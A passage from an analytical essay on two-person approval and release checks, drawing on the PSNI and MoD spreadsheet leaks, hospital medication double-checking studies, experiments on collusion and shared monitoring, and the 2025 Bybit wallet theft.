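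The calculation assumes that the person still examines a table carefully after the software has approved it, but she may not, because seeing the software's recommendation primes her as a colleague's verdict would. She is the only check on problems that the software can't detect, such as disclosure by subtracting one project's table from another's.

Software also can't protect against a dishonest checker the way a second person can. If one person can override a warning and release a file, a friend's request or a checker's stolen account is enough to get data out. This is a good reason to keep two people at OpenSAFELY, where checkers and researchers belong to the same fairly small community. The extra work there is modest. If a review takes 15 minutes on average, a second check of 40 requests a month adds ten hours. The extra work would be much greater for the ONS, with more than 800 projects,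 or UK Biobank, with thousands of researchers.

Large enclaves should probably check every file with software and reserve the second person for trained models, unusual results and requests to override a warning. They should also send a random sample of the routine tables to a second checker who doesn't know the first one's decision. The sample would discourage dishonest checkers, because they couldn't predict which files a colleague would see, and it would begin to show how much a single checker misses.

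## Second checkers who miss the error

On 8 August 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI) accidentally published the surnames, initials, ranks and workplaces of all 9,483 of its officers and staff. It had meant to publish only a table of how many people it employed at each rank. The names were on another sheet of the same spreadsheet, and several people had approved the file without noticing the extra sheet.

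Paramilitary groups still target police officers in Northern Ireland, and many officers hide their job even from friends. Within a week of the release, the Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI) said it was confident that dissident republicans had the list. By October, staff had made about 4,000 requests for threat assessments, some of them duplicates.

### How the spreadsheet passed every check

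The Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI) was answering a freedom of information request made through WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that publishes the replies. *Protecting From Within* (Vickers-Pearson, 2023), an independent review, traced the request through eight members of staff. The *Penalty Notice* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, covers what the PSNI had asked those staff to check.

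An employee in human resources downloaded a single sheet from the personnel system. It had 32 columns of information about everyone in the service. The employee built a table on new sheets in the same Excel file. A colleague then had to delete every sheet except the finished table.

Excel shows each sheet as a tab along the bottom of the window. If there isn't room for all the tabs, three dots at the end of the row show that there are more. While deleting sheets, the colleague scrolled the row to the right, which pushed the tab for the personnel download out of view. Other work then interrupted the task for five to ten minutes. The colleague came back and deleted only the visible tabs, having forgotten the one on the left and not knowing what the dots meant.

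Four more people or teams then looked at the reply:

| Who | What they checked |
|---|---|
| Head of workforce planning | Whether the figures were accurate and answered the request |
| Information officer who had assigned the request | Whether the reply was complete and human resources had identified any harm in releasing it |
| Information officer who sent the reply | Whether the accompanying form recorded any harm |
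| Communications staff | Whether they had any concerns before publication |

The officer who sent the reply tried to paste the table into a letter, but the letter's formatting prevented it, so he or she tidied the spreadsheet's fonts and colours and attached the whole file instead. The file stayed online for about two hours and twenty minutes.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Widespread Security Flaws Blamed for Northern Ireland Police Data Breach*, six staff members failed to notice the extra sheet. The six seem to include the person who deleted the other sheets and someone who mostly forwarded emails, so describing the case as six failed checks for personal data would be misleading. Nobody had asked any of the six to look for hidden data.

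The ICO found no mention of hidden data in the PSNI's instructions, checklists or training for staff who handled these requests. One checklist covered whether the requester's contact details were correct, and another, for replies that a team leader reviewed, covered legal exemptions and spelling. The PSNI told the regulator that its staff had followed the procedure, and it disciplined nobody.

A seventh approver with the same instructions would probably have missed the sheet too. In the formula for correlated checkers, r was close to 1 for this error because the approvers all lacked the same piece of knowledge. They may still have been good at catching other errors, such as a wrong total.

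In January and June 2023, a national police unit had advised forces to use PDF files for such replies. The PSNI emailed this advice to its staff, but they applied it inconsistently because the service had no single written procedure to update. Vickers-Pearson also found that staff described a series of "sign off" steps without a clear definition of what signing off involved.

The procedure had seemed to work until then. The review examined two years of published replies, covering thousands of disclosures, and found them largely free of data breaches. This is some evidence that the staff were competent, but it also means they had little experience of finding serious errors.

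### What would have removed the names

The ICO fined the PSNI £750,000, reduced from £5.6 million under its policy of limiting fines on public bodies. It also described a procedure that might have been adequate, in which the PSNI would send a spreadsheet only if the requester had asked for one. The information officer would check every reply for hidden data, and a team leader would repeat the check on any spreadsheet. Both checks would be on the checklists, and staff would learn how to do them. The PSNI had made these changes by June 2024.

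This version of the second check is much better because it specifies what the second person must look for. Looking for extra sheets is still not enough, because Excel can store the source data for a pivot table (a summary table) within the table. Even after someone deletes the original sheet, a copy of the data may remain that a reader can open by double-clicking a total.

Removing the data is safer than relying on two people to find it. The day after the leak, the PSNI responded by restricting releases to PDFs. It later allowed CSV files too, which hold only the values from one sheet. The ICO agreed that these measures improved security but objected that the law entitles people to ask for a particular format, including Excel. The PSNI could meet such a request by copying only the final values into a new file.

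The PSNI had a filter that could quarantine outgoing emails, but it relied on staff to label sensitive files, and nobody had labelled this one. A filter that scanned file contents could have flagged thousands of names in what was supposed to be a short table.

### The Ministry of Defence's second pair of eyes

The UK Ministry of Defence introduced a second-person check after one data breach and then suffered a much larger one that the check didn't cover. In September 2021, weeks after the Taliban took control of Afghanistan, a team that helped relocate Afghans who had worked with the British sent group emails that exposed the details of 265 people. The team relied on "blind carbon copy", which hides recipients' addresses from one another only if the sender puts them in the right field.

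The ministry responded with a "second pair of eyes" policy, which required a second member of the relocation team to check any email going to multiple external recipients (ICO, 2023). The ICO recommends bulk email services or similar tools for sensitive information, which would make the mistake harder to commit.

In February 2022, a soldier emailed a spreadsheet to a trusted contact outside the government, thinking it contained about 150 applications for relocation. Hidden rows held details of thousands more people, according to Arab News' *‘Chaotic’ UK Ministry of Defense criticized over Afghan data leak*. Vibe 107.6's *MoD breach was foreseeable failure that left Afghans in danger, say MPs* puts the total at more than 18,500 applicants. The UK Ministry of Defence did not discover the leak until August 2023, and a court order kept it secret until July 2025.

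The policy as the ICO described it would not have applied to this email, because it covered messages from one team to several outsiders and the soldier was writing to one. Even if a colleague had done the kind of check the policy seems to have been meant to require, she would have looked at the address, which was correct. She would have had to look for hidden rows to prevent the leak.

The ministry had designed its check around the previous mistake. Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, said that the ministry should have heeded the 2021 breaches as a warning. In July 2026, the Commons Defence Committee similarly called the 2022 leak a "foreseeable systemic failure" and identified unsuitable tools and weak procedures among its causes (Markson, 2026, *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find*). Both committees had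 hindsight, but the general risk of sending personal data in spreadsheets was well known by 2022. The ICO had published guidance on hidden data in 2018.

### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

These cases show how a second check can fail, but not how often one succeeds. Hospitals provide better evidence because many require two nurses to check certain medicines, and researchers can compare what a nurse gave with what a doctor prescribed.

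In an independent check on a ward, the second nurse works out the dose herself. In a primed check, she only has to agree with the first nurse, who might hold up a syringe and say, "This is five millilitres, isn't it?"

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) is a study of 298 nurses who gave 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. Observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who didn't know how each dose had been checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

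The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses gave 92.5% of these a primed check and 1% (36 doses) an independent check. The remaining 6.5% received an incomplete check or none.

For doses that required a double-check, the odds of an error were 11% lower when nurses did one, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the study doesn't rule out a useful benefit or a modest harm. The comparison group was small, with only 231 doses that didn't get a full double-check.

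Nurses also chose to double-check about a quarter of the 1,577 doses for which the hospital didn't require it. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these doses (interval 5% to 46%). Perhaps a nurse who asks for help because something looks odd gets a more careful check than one who is following a rule. But the researchers did not assign the checks at random, so the nurses who asked may also have been more careful in general.

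Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours for every thousand doses. A hospital could use that time for other safety measures, so a small benefit might not justify the rule.

The wider evidence is also thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) identified 13 relevant studies and rated three as good quality. One of these found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and the third measured only how often staff followed the double-checking rule. Compliance ranged from 52% to 97% across the studies that measured it. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones, and none measured harm to patients.

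Some evidence from randomized trials is favourable. An older review by Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara (2012), *Double checking the administration of medicines*, described a trial in which errors fell 29%, from 2.98 per thousand medicines with one nurse to 2.12 with two. If the first nurse in each pair was as careful as a nurse working alone, the second nurse missed about 71% of the errors that reached her. At the children's hospital's 6.4 minutes per check, preventing one error would take about 124 hours. This estimate is rough, because the two studies took place decades apart and counted errors differently.

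*A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass et al., 2018) tested 43 pairs of nurses in a simulated emergency with planted errors. When the dose was wrong for the patient's weight, 9% of those using a single check noticed, compared with 33% of those using a double-check. When the vial contained the wrong drug, 54% and 100% noticed. The sample was too small to measure either effect precisely, and the result for the dosing error was compatible with no effect. Two-thirds of the double-checks missed the wrong dose, which takes a recalculation to detect, whereas a wrong vial can be detected by comparing its label with the prescription.

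### Experiments on shared monitoring

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Dietlind Cymek, a psychologist in Berlin, tested in the laboratory whether people become less careful when they know that someone else is checking too. Her participants worked in a simulated control room, where one of their tasks was to monitor an automated process for failures. Some did this alone, while others believed that a partner was monitoring the same process.

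In a paper subtitled "Four Eyes Don't See More Than Two, if Everyone Turns a Blind Eye," participants who monitored automation with a partner checked it less and caught fewer of its failures than those who worked alone. The reduction was large enough to cancel the expected advantage of a second person.

In this experiment, the partners watched the same process in parallel. In many release procedures, the second person sees something that the first has already approved. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested a version of this sequence with a robot as the first checker. Forty-two people looked for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards that the robot had already inspected and marked. The robot was usually right, but it missed five defects.

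People working alone missed an average of 16% of those five defects, finding 4.2, while people working after the robot found 3.3 and missed 34%, about twice as many.

The two groups spent a similar amount of time on the boards and looked at almost the whole surface. Both said they had tried hard. The researchers suggested that the people working with the robot had looked at the same things but paid less attention. If so, an organization could not detect the problem by timing its approvers or recording whether they had scrolled to the end of a file. Such records can identify someone who approves a long document in two seconds, but they can't show that a slower reader was concentrating.

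A second check can still be useful despite the result of the robot experiment. Suppose a first checker misses 5% of defects and a second misses 34% of what remains. Together they miss 1.7%, far fewer than a person working alone. If the second checker were as alert as someone working alone, the pair would miss 0.8%. The second checker's inattention roughly doubles the number of missed defects, but most of the benefit of the second check remains.

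The sample was small, the task lasted one session, and the first checker was a machine. If the first checker were a colleague, her reputation or the risk of embarrassing her might make people more or less careful. Real checkers also have months or years to get used to each other.

### Why attention falls

Psychologists use the term social loafing for putting less effort into shared work than into the same work done alone. People may loaf simply because responsibility seems shared, even if they don't trust the other person's ability or know what that person has found. Sagan made the same point about guards who each assume that another will do the work. The 2018 experiment is fairly direct evidence for this, since participants with partners had the same task as those without. An organization can reduce the temptation to loaf by giving each checker a separate item to look for and later telling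 each one what they missed.

Trust in the first checker works differently, because it depends on that person's answer or record. A nurse who hears "five millilitres" from an experienced colleague has reason to think five is correct. At the PSNI, the information officers relied on human resources to say whether the release would cause harm. Much of this trust is reasonable, and an organization would get little done without it. It becomes a problem when the second person's signature seems to confirm something that only the first person examined. Hiding the first answer until the second person has recorded her own removes some of this influence, although she may still know who prepared the file.

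Rare errors are hard to find, even for someone working alone. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for a target in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything learn to stop looking sooner and to report that nothing is there when they are unsure. This could affect the second checker in a release procedure more than the first, because an effective first checker removes most of the errors that would keep the second alert.

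This makes the robot experiment harder to interpret. The people who worked after the robot had few unmarked defects to find, whereas those who worked alone had to find all of them. The lower detection rate could therefore reflect trust in the robot, shared responsibility, the rarity of unmarked defects, or some mixture. An employer may not need to know the cause to predict the effect, but does need to know it to choose a remedy. Hiding the robot's marks would reduce the influence of its answers, but dangerous files would still be rare.

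Time pressure is in some ways the weakest explanation for these cases, though it is the most familiar. The PSNI replied on the third working day after the request, although the law allows 20, and the head of workforce planning received the spreadsheet the day before it was due. But neither investigation concluded that haste caused the leak. The interruption is a more plausible contributor, because the employee had to remember which tab was still out of view. A procedure that creates a new file for the final table would remove the need to keep track of hidden tabs.

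The pressure is more obvious in hospitals, where an independent check requires a second nurse to leave her own patients, find the prescription and repeat the calculation. A primed check saves some of that time and still allows both nurses to sign. Over months, this can lead to a form of procedural drift in which a rule requiring independent checks becomes a habit of asking a colleague to agree.

### Whether independence would solve the problem

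Supporters of double-checking can fairly reply that many of the disappointing results are about primed checks. The observations at the children's hospital included only 36 independently checked doses, too few to show much about whether independent checks work. If nurses made an error in 10% of doses, for example, 36 doses would contain three or four errors on average. Even if independent checks halved the error rate, nobody could reliably detect the difference in such a small sample.

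The reply is right about what two careful people could achieve, but the hospital's result still matters to anyone considering a two-person rule. Nurses did the required double-check more than nine times out of ten, though almost never independently. An organization that adopts such a rule should expect primed checks unless something prevents them.

Software can keep two checkers from influencing each other more easily than a hospital ward can. OpenSAFELY's release system, for instance, hides each output checker's vote from the other until both have voted. A release system can also choose the second checker and withhold the first one's comments. The two checkers could still discuss the file outside the system, but that would take deliberate effort, whereas nurses tend to share their answers unless they try not to.

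Even a fully independent check can't make up for knowledge that both people lack, such as what Excel's three dots mean. Giving the second person different training or a different tool, such as a program that lists every sheet and hidden row, would help more.

A trial comparing independent and primed checks directly would have to be large. Suppose that primed checks leave 2.12 errors per thousand doses, the two-nurse rate in the older trial, and that independent checks would halve this. Researchers would need about 22,000 doses in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if error rates differed between wards. If serious errors were equally rare in data releases, a service with 40 requests a month would need about 90 years to run a trial of the same size.

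Planting errors would be quicker. A release service could add test files with known problems to its checkers' normal work, and block their release regardless of what the checkers decided. With about 60 planted files in each group, it would have a good chance of distinguishing a 70% detection rate from a 90% one. Occasional tests would also keep checkers used to finding problems. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped people search better once targets became rare again.

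Such tests only measure whether checkers catch the kinds of error that somebody thinks to plant. By planting wrong totals, the PSNI would not have learned whether its checkers would notice a hidden sheet. It could have got the idea of planting one from the ICO, which had warned about hidden data in spreadsheets in its guidance five years before the leak.

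## Whether two people collude

An attentive, well-trained approver can still let a stolen file through if she is in on the theft. Economists and psychologists have tested how readily people cheat together in games played for small sums, and in several of these games people cheated more in pairs than alone.

### Bribing two officials instead of one

The four-eyes principle is the usual name in business and government for requiring two people to take part in a decision. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it on 192 participants in Munich. They played ten rounds with the same partners, and the instructions didn't mention bribery. With one official, each round went like this:

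1. A briber sends the official up to 12 points, each worth five cents, and the experimenter triples the amount.
2. The official accepts or rejects the money. Rejecting it sends two-thirds to the public.
3. An official who has accepted decides whether to return the favour, which gives the briber 16 points, costs the official 4 and costs the public 24.

The "public" was a group of other participants or, in some sessions, a donation to Doctors Without Borders.

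In half of the sessions, two officials decided together. Each first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange text messages for a minute. If they disagreed even after that, the honest choice prevailed, so either official could block a corrupt deal.

Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official. With two officials, they succeeded 47% of the time when each received the full bribe and 42% when they split it. If two officials had each been willing 25% of the time, independently of each other, both would have agreed only about 6% of the time. Bribers offered 4.2 points on average when two officials had to share the bribe, compared with 3.2 for a lone official.

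The veto did little because the officials who held it gave in. When each received the full bribe, the two disagreed at first in 32% of cases, and 73% of those disagreements ended in a corrupt deal. When they split the bribe, the figures were 39% and 53%. More than half of the statements in their messages were about how to keep receiving bribes. About 12% mentioned the harm to others, and the partner usually replied with an argument about profit.

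If the first refusal had been final, corrupt deals would have succeeded only 24% and 22% of the time, about as often as with one official. This assumes the officials would have made the same first choices under that rule. The result suggests that a release system should record a refusal at once and send any appeal to someone else, so that nobody can persuade the approver to reverse it.

The experiment is less damning than it looks, because a lone official who kept the bribe and gave nothing in return counted as an honest outcome. Some deals probably failed because of greed. Pairs seem to have been better at seeing that returning the favour would bring more bribes, since they tended to reward large bribes and refuse small ones. An approver who takes a thief's money and then rejects his file is dishonest but still stops the theft.

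*Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) put the second person on the briber's side instead. This made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. So the effect of adding a person depends on which decision that person shares. Paying a bribe means giving up money in the hope of a return, and a cautious partner may be more persuasive about that decision than about a bribe that has already arrived.

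### What the second person stands to gain

Weisel and Shalvi, in *Corrupt Collaboration* (2015), used a simpler game. Two people each rolled a die in private and reported the number, and the second person saw the first person's report before rolling. If the reported numbers matched, each earned that number in euros. Otherwise they earned nothing. Each pair played 20 rounds, and the experimenters paid them for one round chosen at random.

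Nobody could check the rolls, but honest pairs would match only one time in six on average. Weisel and Shalvi also varied the second player's pay and had some people roll both dice alone.

| Arrangement | Matches reported |
|---|---|
| Expected from honest players | 16.7% |
| Pair, both earning the matching number | 81.5% |
| Pair, second player earning €1 for any match | 61% |
| Pair, second player earning €1 whatever happened | 41.5% |
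| One person rolling both dice | 54.9% |

An approver on a fixed salary is most like the players who earned €1 whatever happened. These players gained nothing by lying, but they still reported matches more than twice as often as honest players would, apparently to help their partners. They reported fewer matches than people working alone, but with only 20 pairs, the difference could be due to chance.

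Changing the first player's pay had almost the same effect as changing the second player's, even though only the second could complete a match. The second players were probably responding to what their partners did. In five of the 20 pairs with equal pay, the first player reported a six in every round, and the second player matched every one. In the other 15 pairs, only five second players reported a match every time. A long run of sixes made the offer to cheat clear enough that nobody had to propose it.

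The result held up when Weisel and Shalvi repeated the experiment in Britain, and doubling the stakes made no difference. By 2021, researchers had used the dice game in ten papers. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined these with other experiments in which groups could lie for money, covering 10,923 participants and 21 tasks. In the versions of the dice game with equal pay, second players reported matches an average of 52% of the time. That is three times the honest rate but well below the original 81.5%, and close to what Weisel and Shalvi found for people working alone. Some of the later experiments tried to raise or lower the amount of lying, so the average isn't a clean replication, but the original gap between pairs and individuals may have been unusually large.

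Leib and colleagues cite three studies in which people lied more when collaborating, but they did not compare groups with individuals themselves. They scored each group from 0% for honesty to 100% for the largest possible gain from lying. Groups whose members earned different amounts scored somewhat lower than groups with equal pay, but the difference was not statistically significant. Weisel and Shalvi's direct comparison therefore supports keeping the approver's pay separate from the requester's more strongly than the combined evidence does. Groups of three were about as dishonest as groups of two, so adding a third person who shares the gain may not help much.

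Data Colada, a blog about research methods, has criticized an earlier meta-analysis that used a similar score, arguing that even simple coin-flip experiments differ too much to combine. The objection applies at least as strongly to this meta-analysis, which combines 21 different tasks, so its overall average of about 36% means little. Comparisons within a single experiment are more informative.

### Conversation and familiar partners

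Pairs who can talk seem to cheat more. Mathilde Tønnesen and colleagues found this in two experiments, even when the conversation was casual and unrelated to the task, according to Aarhus University's *Communication increases collaborative corruption*. Tønnesen notes in Aarhus University's *Communication encourages groups to cheat* that the participants had never met. A few minutes of small talk may therefore make an approver less independent, even if she doesn't know the requester.

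The evidence is mixed. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, found that communication had no significant effect on whether people took bribes, but this was a student's seminar paper and carries less weight. Krasteva (2025), in *What Do You Recommend?*, argued that conversation can pull a team towards misreporting because honest members are more likely than dishonest ones to adjust to what they think their teammates do. The Munich officials who gave up their vetoes fit this explanation.

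Pairs can also become more dishonest the longer they work together. In the repeated dice games that Leib and colleagues analysed, both players lied more as the rounds went on. Pairs whose first player opened with a six went on to score 52%, compared with 20% for other pairs. Some of those opening sixes were honest rolls, so the gap probably understates the effect of starting with a lie.

Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that cheating together brought leaders and subordinates closer and increased their trust in each other. Something similar could happen between a requester and a regular approver. If the approver lets the requester skip a form, each has a reason to keep quiet about the other, and the requester has learned that the approver will bend a rule.

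### From students to screened staff

None of these players risked prison, whereas an employee who helps steal a secret file could lose her career and her freedom. Leib and colleagues included only experiments without punishment for lying, and Schikora's participants earned an average of €14.37. A student who falsely reports a six takes a few euros from a research budget.

Modest changes to the setting make a large difference. Laboratory groups scored 47% on Leib and colleagues' measure, compared with 13% for field groups, possibly because people who volunteer for paid experiments care more about money. Groups also scored about 17 percentage points lower when their lies hurt another person or a charity instead of the experimenter.

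Choosing the right people may also help. Leib and colleagues describe an experiment that first sorted participants into rule followers and rule violators. Pairs of rule followers scored 16%, and pairs of violators scored 41%. This is encouraging for organizations that screen staff, but a background check may not identify the same people as a laboratory test.

More basically, the person acting alone in the games is an ordinary participant who might or might not cheat, while the requester in a data theft has already decided to steal and would succeed if nobody else had to approve the request. Even if approvers joined in 47% of the time, the rule would stop more than half of the attempts. The games are evidence against a two-person rule only if having a partner leads people to steal who would not have done so alone.

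That is plausible for small breaches, such as waving through a friend's late request. The missile officers at Malmstrom who shared exam answers behaved much like the dice players. It is much less plausible for a crime with a long prison sentence, where the first person has to make a dangerous proposal that he can't pass off as luck.

The rate at which people agree to collude is hard to estimate from real cases. John Walker found accomplices for his spying among friends and relatives, but his case doesn't show how often people refuse. There is no record when someone turns down a thief and tells nobody, or when a colluding pair is never caught.

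### How easily a thief finds a partner

Suppose that 50 people may approve a release, and that each has a 1% chance of being willing to help steal data, independently of the others. The 1% is an invented figure. The chance that at least one of the 50 is willing is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

A thief who can recognize a willing colleague and choose any approver succeeds 39% of the time. If the system assigns one approver at random, the chance that the approver is willing is 1%.

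One approver chosen at random is a better defence against collusion than two chosen by the thief. If the rule required two approvers but let the thief choose both, he would need at least two willing colleagues among the 50, and the chance that there are two is about 9%.

The 39% is too high if the thief can find out who is willing only by asking. Suppose he asks colleagues one by one, in random order, until one agrees or reports him. His chances then depend on how often honest colleagues report him.

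| Chance that an honest colleague reports him | He finds a partner | Someone reports him first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39% | 0% |
| 1% | 32% | 32% |
| 10% | 9% | 91% |
| 50% | 2% | 98% |

Even a 10% reporting rate removes most of the thief's advantage, so an organization gains a lot by making reporting easy. But a real thief would start with friends rather than ask people in random order, because friends are more likely to agree and less likely to report him.

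Willingness may also cluster within groups, such as a team that shares a grievance. For the same 1% average, clustering makes the organization less likely to have any willing approvers, but more likely to have several if it has one. Requiring a second approver from the same team would then add little protection.

### What random assignment can and cannot add

Random assignment works only if the thief can't keep trying. Suppose he has one accomplice among 50 approvers. Each draw has a 2% chance of picking her. If he can cancel and resubmit a request to get a new draw, he has a better than even chance of getting her within 35 attempts. A system can prevent this by keeping the same approver when someone resubmits a file.

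The system should also lock a file's contents before it randomly selects the approver. Otherwise a thief can submit harmless files as part of his normal work and swap in the stolen one when the system selects his accomplice. OpenSAFELY's safeguards against altering a submitted file would prevent this.

The draw also needs a reasonably large pool. If only three approvers are on duty at night and one is the accomplice, the thief can wait for her shift and have a one-in-three chance of drawing her for each request. Whoever administers the draw must not be able to request releases, or he could assign a friend to approve his own request.

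With these conditions in place, honest mistakes become the larger problem. Let c be the chance that the assigned approver is willing to collude, and m the chance that an honest approver misses a stolen file. The chance that the file gets out is:

P(release) = c + (1 − c)m

If c is 1% and m is 10%, the file gets out 10.9% of the time. Eliminating collusion would reduce this only to 10%, while halving the honest approver's miss rate would reduce it to about 6%. An organization that already assigns approvers at random should therefore focus next on helping them recognize a bad file.

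Rotation protects less well against a single theft. If a team gets a new approver each month from a published schedule, the chance that at least one of the year's 12 approvers is willing to collude is about 11%, compared with 1% for one permanent approver. A patient thief who knows the schedule and his colleagues can wait for a willing approver's month and make no risky requests before then.

However, the 1% for a permanent approver is unlikely to stay that low, because she and the requester have years to become friends and excuse each other's shortcuts. Rotating approvers limits this. It also interrupts thefts that need repeated help, and a new approver may question something her predecessor always let through. Rotation is therefore more useful against slow leaks than against someone who only needs to send one valuable file.

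An approver from another team is less likely to be the requester's friend, and she gains nothing if his project meets its deadline. But she may not understand what he is sending. Suppose using outsiders halves c to 0.5% but doubles m to 20%. The stolen file then gets out 20.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as with an approver from the requester's own team.

Requiring one approver of each kind would be much safer. If the system picks both at random and their failures are independent, the file gets past both only about 2% of the time. If the requester may choose the one from his own team, he can choose an accomplice, and the chance returns to about 20%.

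## The Bybit theft: approvers deceived about what they signed

Choosing approvers at random can keep a thief from using an accomplice, but it doesn't help if every approver sees the same false information on screen. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a Dubai-based cryptocurrency exchange, after three executives approved what looked like a routine transfer. No published investigation suggests that any of them was dishonest.

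### How a shared wallet works

Ethereum is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and its currency is ether. Anyone who has the private key to an ordinary account can spend the ether in it, and no bank can reverse the payment.

A shared wallet replaces the single key with a program on the ledger, called a smart contract. The contract holds the money and carries out an instruction only if enough of the listed people have signed it. Bybit's wallet needed signatures from three of six signers, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025). Signers often keep their keys in hardware wallets, small devices that sign internally so that the key never reaches a computer.

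The contract takes instructions as strings of numbers, so people usually write and read them through a website. Bybit used a free one from a company called Safe. The first signer proposes a payment there and signs it. Safe's server then shows the proposal to the others, who sign in turn. Once there are three signatures, anyone can send the instruction to Ethereum, where the contract checks the signatures and carries out the instruction.

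### What happened on 21 February

Bybit kept most of its ether in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline. That day it was making a scheduled transfer to a hot wallet, which is connected to the internet, according to a Bybit statement (2025). Its chief executive, Ben Zhou, was at home in Singapore. Nobody at the company could make a transfer alone, so he and two other executives had to approve it. About half an hour after he signed, the chief financial officer phoned to tell him that all the ether was gone, according to *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted by the Oman Observer.

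Zhou was the last to sign. He later said that he had been on Safe's genuine website and that it displayed the right address and transaction, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. He also said he hadn't checked the details on his Ledger hardware wallet before approving.

The thieves had altered Safe's website. In a statement published by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), Safe traced the attack to the compromised computer of one of its developers. Sikder (2025) reported in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* that Sygnia, a security firm hired by Bybit, found the altered code in browser files on all three signers' computers. The thieves had apparently added the code two days before the theft. It acted only on Bybit's wallet and one other address, so Safe's other customers had no reason to notice anything wrong. Two minutes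 after the theft, the thieves put clean files back.

Sygnia found no intrusion into Bybit's own systems, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). Five days after the theft, the FBI attributed it to North Korean hackers in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

The forensic findings fit a compromised supplier better than phishing of the signers, which some accounts, including *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026), give as the cause. Training Bybit's executives to recognize fake websites would not have helped, because they were on the real one. Such training might have helped at Safe, where a developer fell for a social engineering attack, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*.

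### What the signers authorized

The three executives thought they were approving a payment, but the instruction they signed replaced the wallet's program with one the thieves had written. This gave the thieves control of the wallet.

The new program let the thieves withdraw everything without further signatures, so the loss was not limited to the amount shown on the screen. They emptied the wallet within 13 blocks, the batches in which Ethereum records transactions, which takes about two and a half minutes at 12 seconds a block. They took roughly 401,000 ether, worth $1.07 billion, and three related tokens worth about $330 million, according to *RiskTagger* (2025). Other estimates of the total are as high as $1.5 billion.

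*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs what each signer could have seen. The website probably showed all three the intended transfer. The hardware wallets received the real instruction, but most of it was a long string of characters that few people could interpret. The thieves had also named their function "transfer", so even someone who decoded part of the string would have found a familiar word.

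The clearest warning was the instruction's operation type. It was 1, which makes the wallet run another program's code as if it were its own, while Bybit's ordinary ether transfers had a type of 0. But Bybit had approved a legitimate type 1 instruction in January, so a signer who noticed the 1 might still have thought it was normal.

How much blame the signers deserve depends on whether a careful check would have exposed the deception. CertiK emphasizes that a signer failed to verify the details on the Ledger. Rivas and colleagues agree that the signers approved without checking carefully, but argue that designers should expect this. Their view is more useful for designing an approval system, because executives can reasonably compare an address and an amount on a small screen, but a procedure that relies on them to decode a program will eventually fail.

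### One website behind three signatures

Three people at Bybit approved the transfer, each with a separate computer and key, but all three relied on the same source of readable information about it. The thieves altered that source to deceive all three, and did not need an accomplice at Bybit or a stolen key.

If a thief has a 5% chance of taking over any one signer's computer, independently of the others, his chance of taking over at least three of six is about 0.2%. If he has the same 5% chance of taking over a website that all six signers rely on, he has a 5% chance of being able to deceive as many of them as he needs, which is more than 20 times as high. Requiring all six to sign would make the first attack almost impossible but would not reduce the chance of the second.

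Closer attention to the website would not have helped either, because nothing on it was visibly wrong.

Shared dependence is easy to miss because organizations tend to examine the parts that look dangerous. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* reports that experts had audited the contract that held Bybit's money but not the website where people approved transfers. To judge how independent its approvers are, an organization should list everything they all rely on, including the software that displays the request and the people who can change that software.

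### Binding an approval to its content and destination

An approval is safe only if it applies to one exact thing. Ethereum's signatures do this well, because each covers the whole instruction and becomes invalid if a single digit changes. At Bybit, the signatures correctly authorized the instruction that the devices had received, but that instruction did not match the transfer that the executives had read.

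Safe's server could have caught the substitution. The thieves' code had the signer's device sign the false instruction, then attached that signature to the original instruction and sent both to the server. The signature and instruction did not match, but the server apparently accepted them and passed the original to the next signer. Rivas and colleagues report that Safe has since added a check that rejects such mismatches. The check would have blocked this version of the attack, but they point out that thieves who control the website's code can also change what the page displays.

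Many office systems are weaker because a manager approves a numbered request while the file stays in a folder where someone can still replace it. The system can instead calculate a fingerprint of the file, as ICANN's staff do with Verisign's requests, and attach the approval to that fingerprint. It then recalculates the fingerprint immediately before release and stops the release if it has changed.

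The approval must also cover the destination. Otherwise, someone with permission to send a file to a colleague's laptop could send the same file to a server abroad. Similarly, European payment rules require the code that authorizes a bank customer's payment to be specific to the amount and the payee, and to become invalid if either changes.

*Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes extending this rule to cryptocurrency. Independent signers would each work out what an instruction does from its exact bytes rather than from what a website displays. Each approval would work only once and count towards a spending limit, so a thief could not reuse it or split a large theft into many small payments. Changes to a wallet's program would require a separate approval process, so even an inattentive signer could not change the program by approving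 an ordinary payment.

### A separate place to read the request

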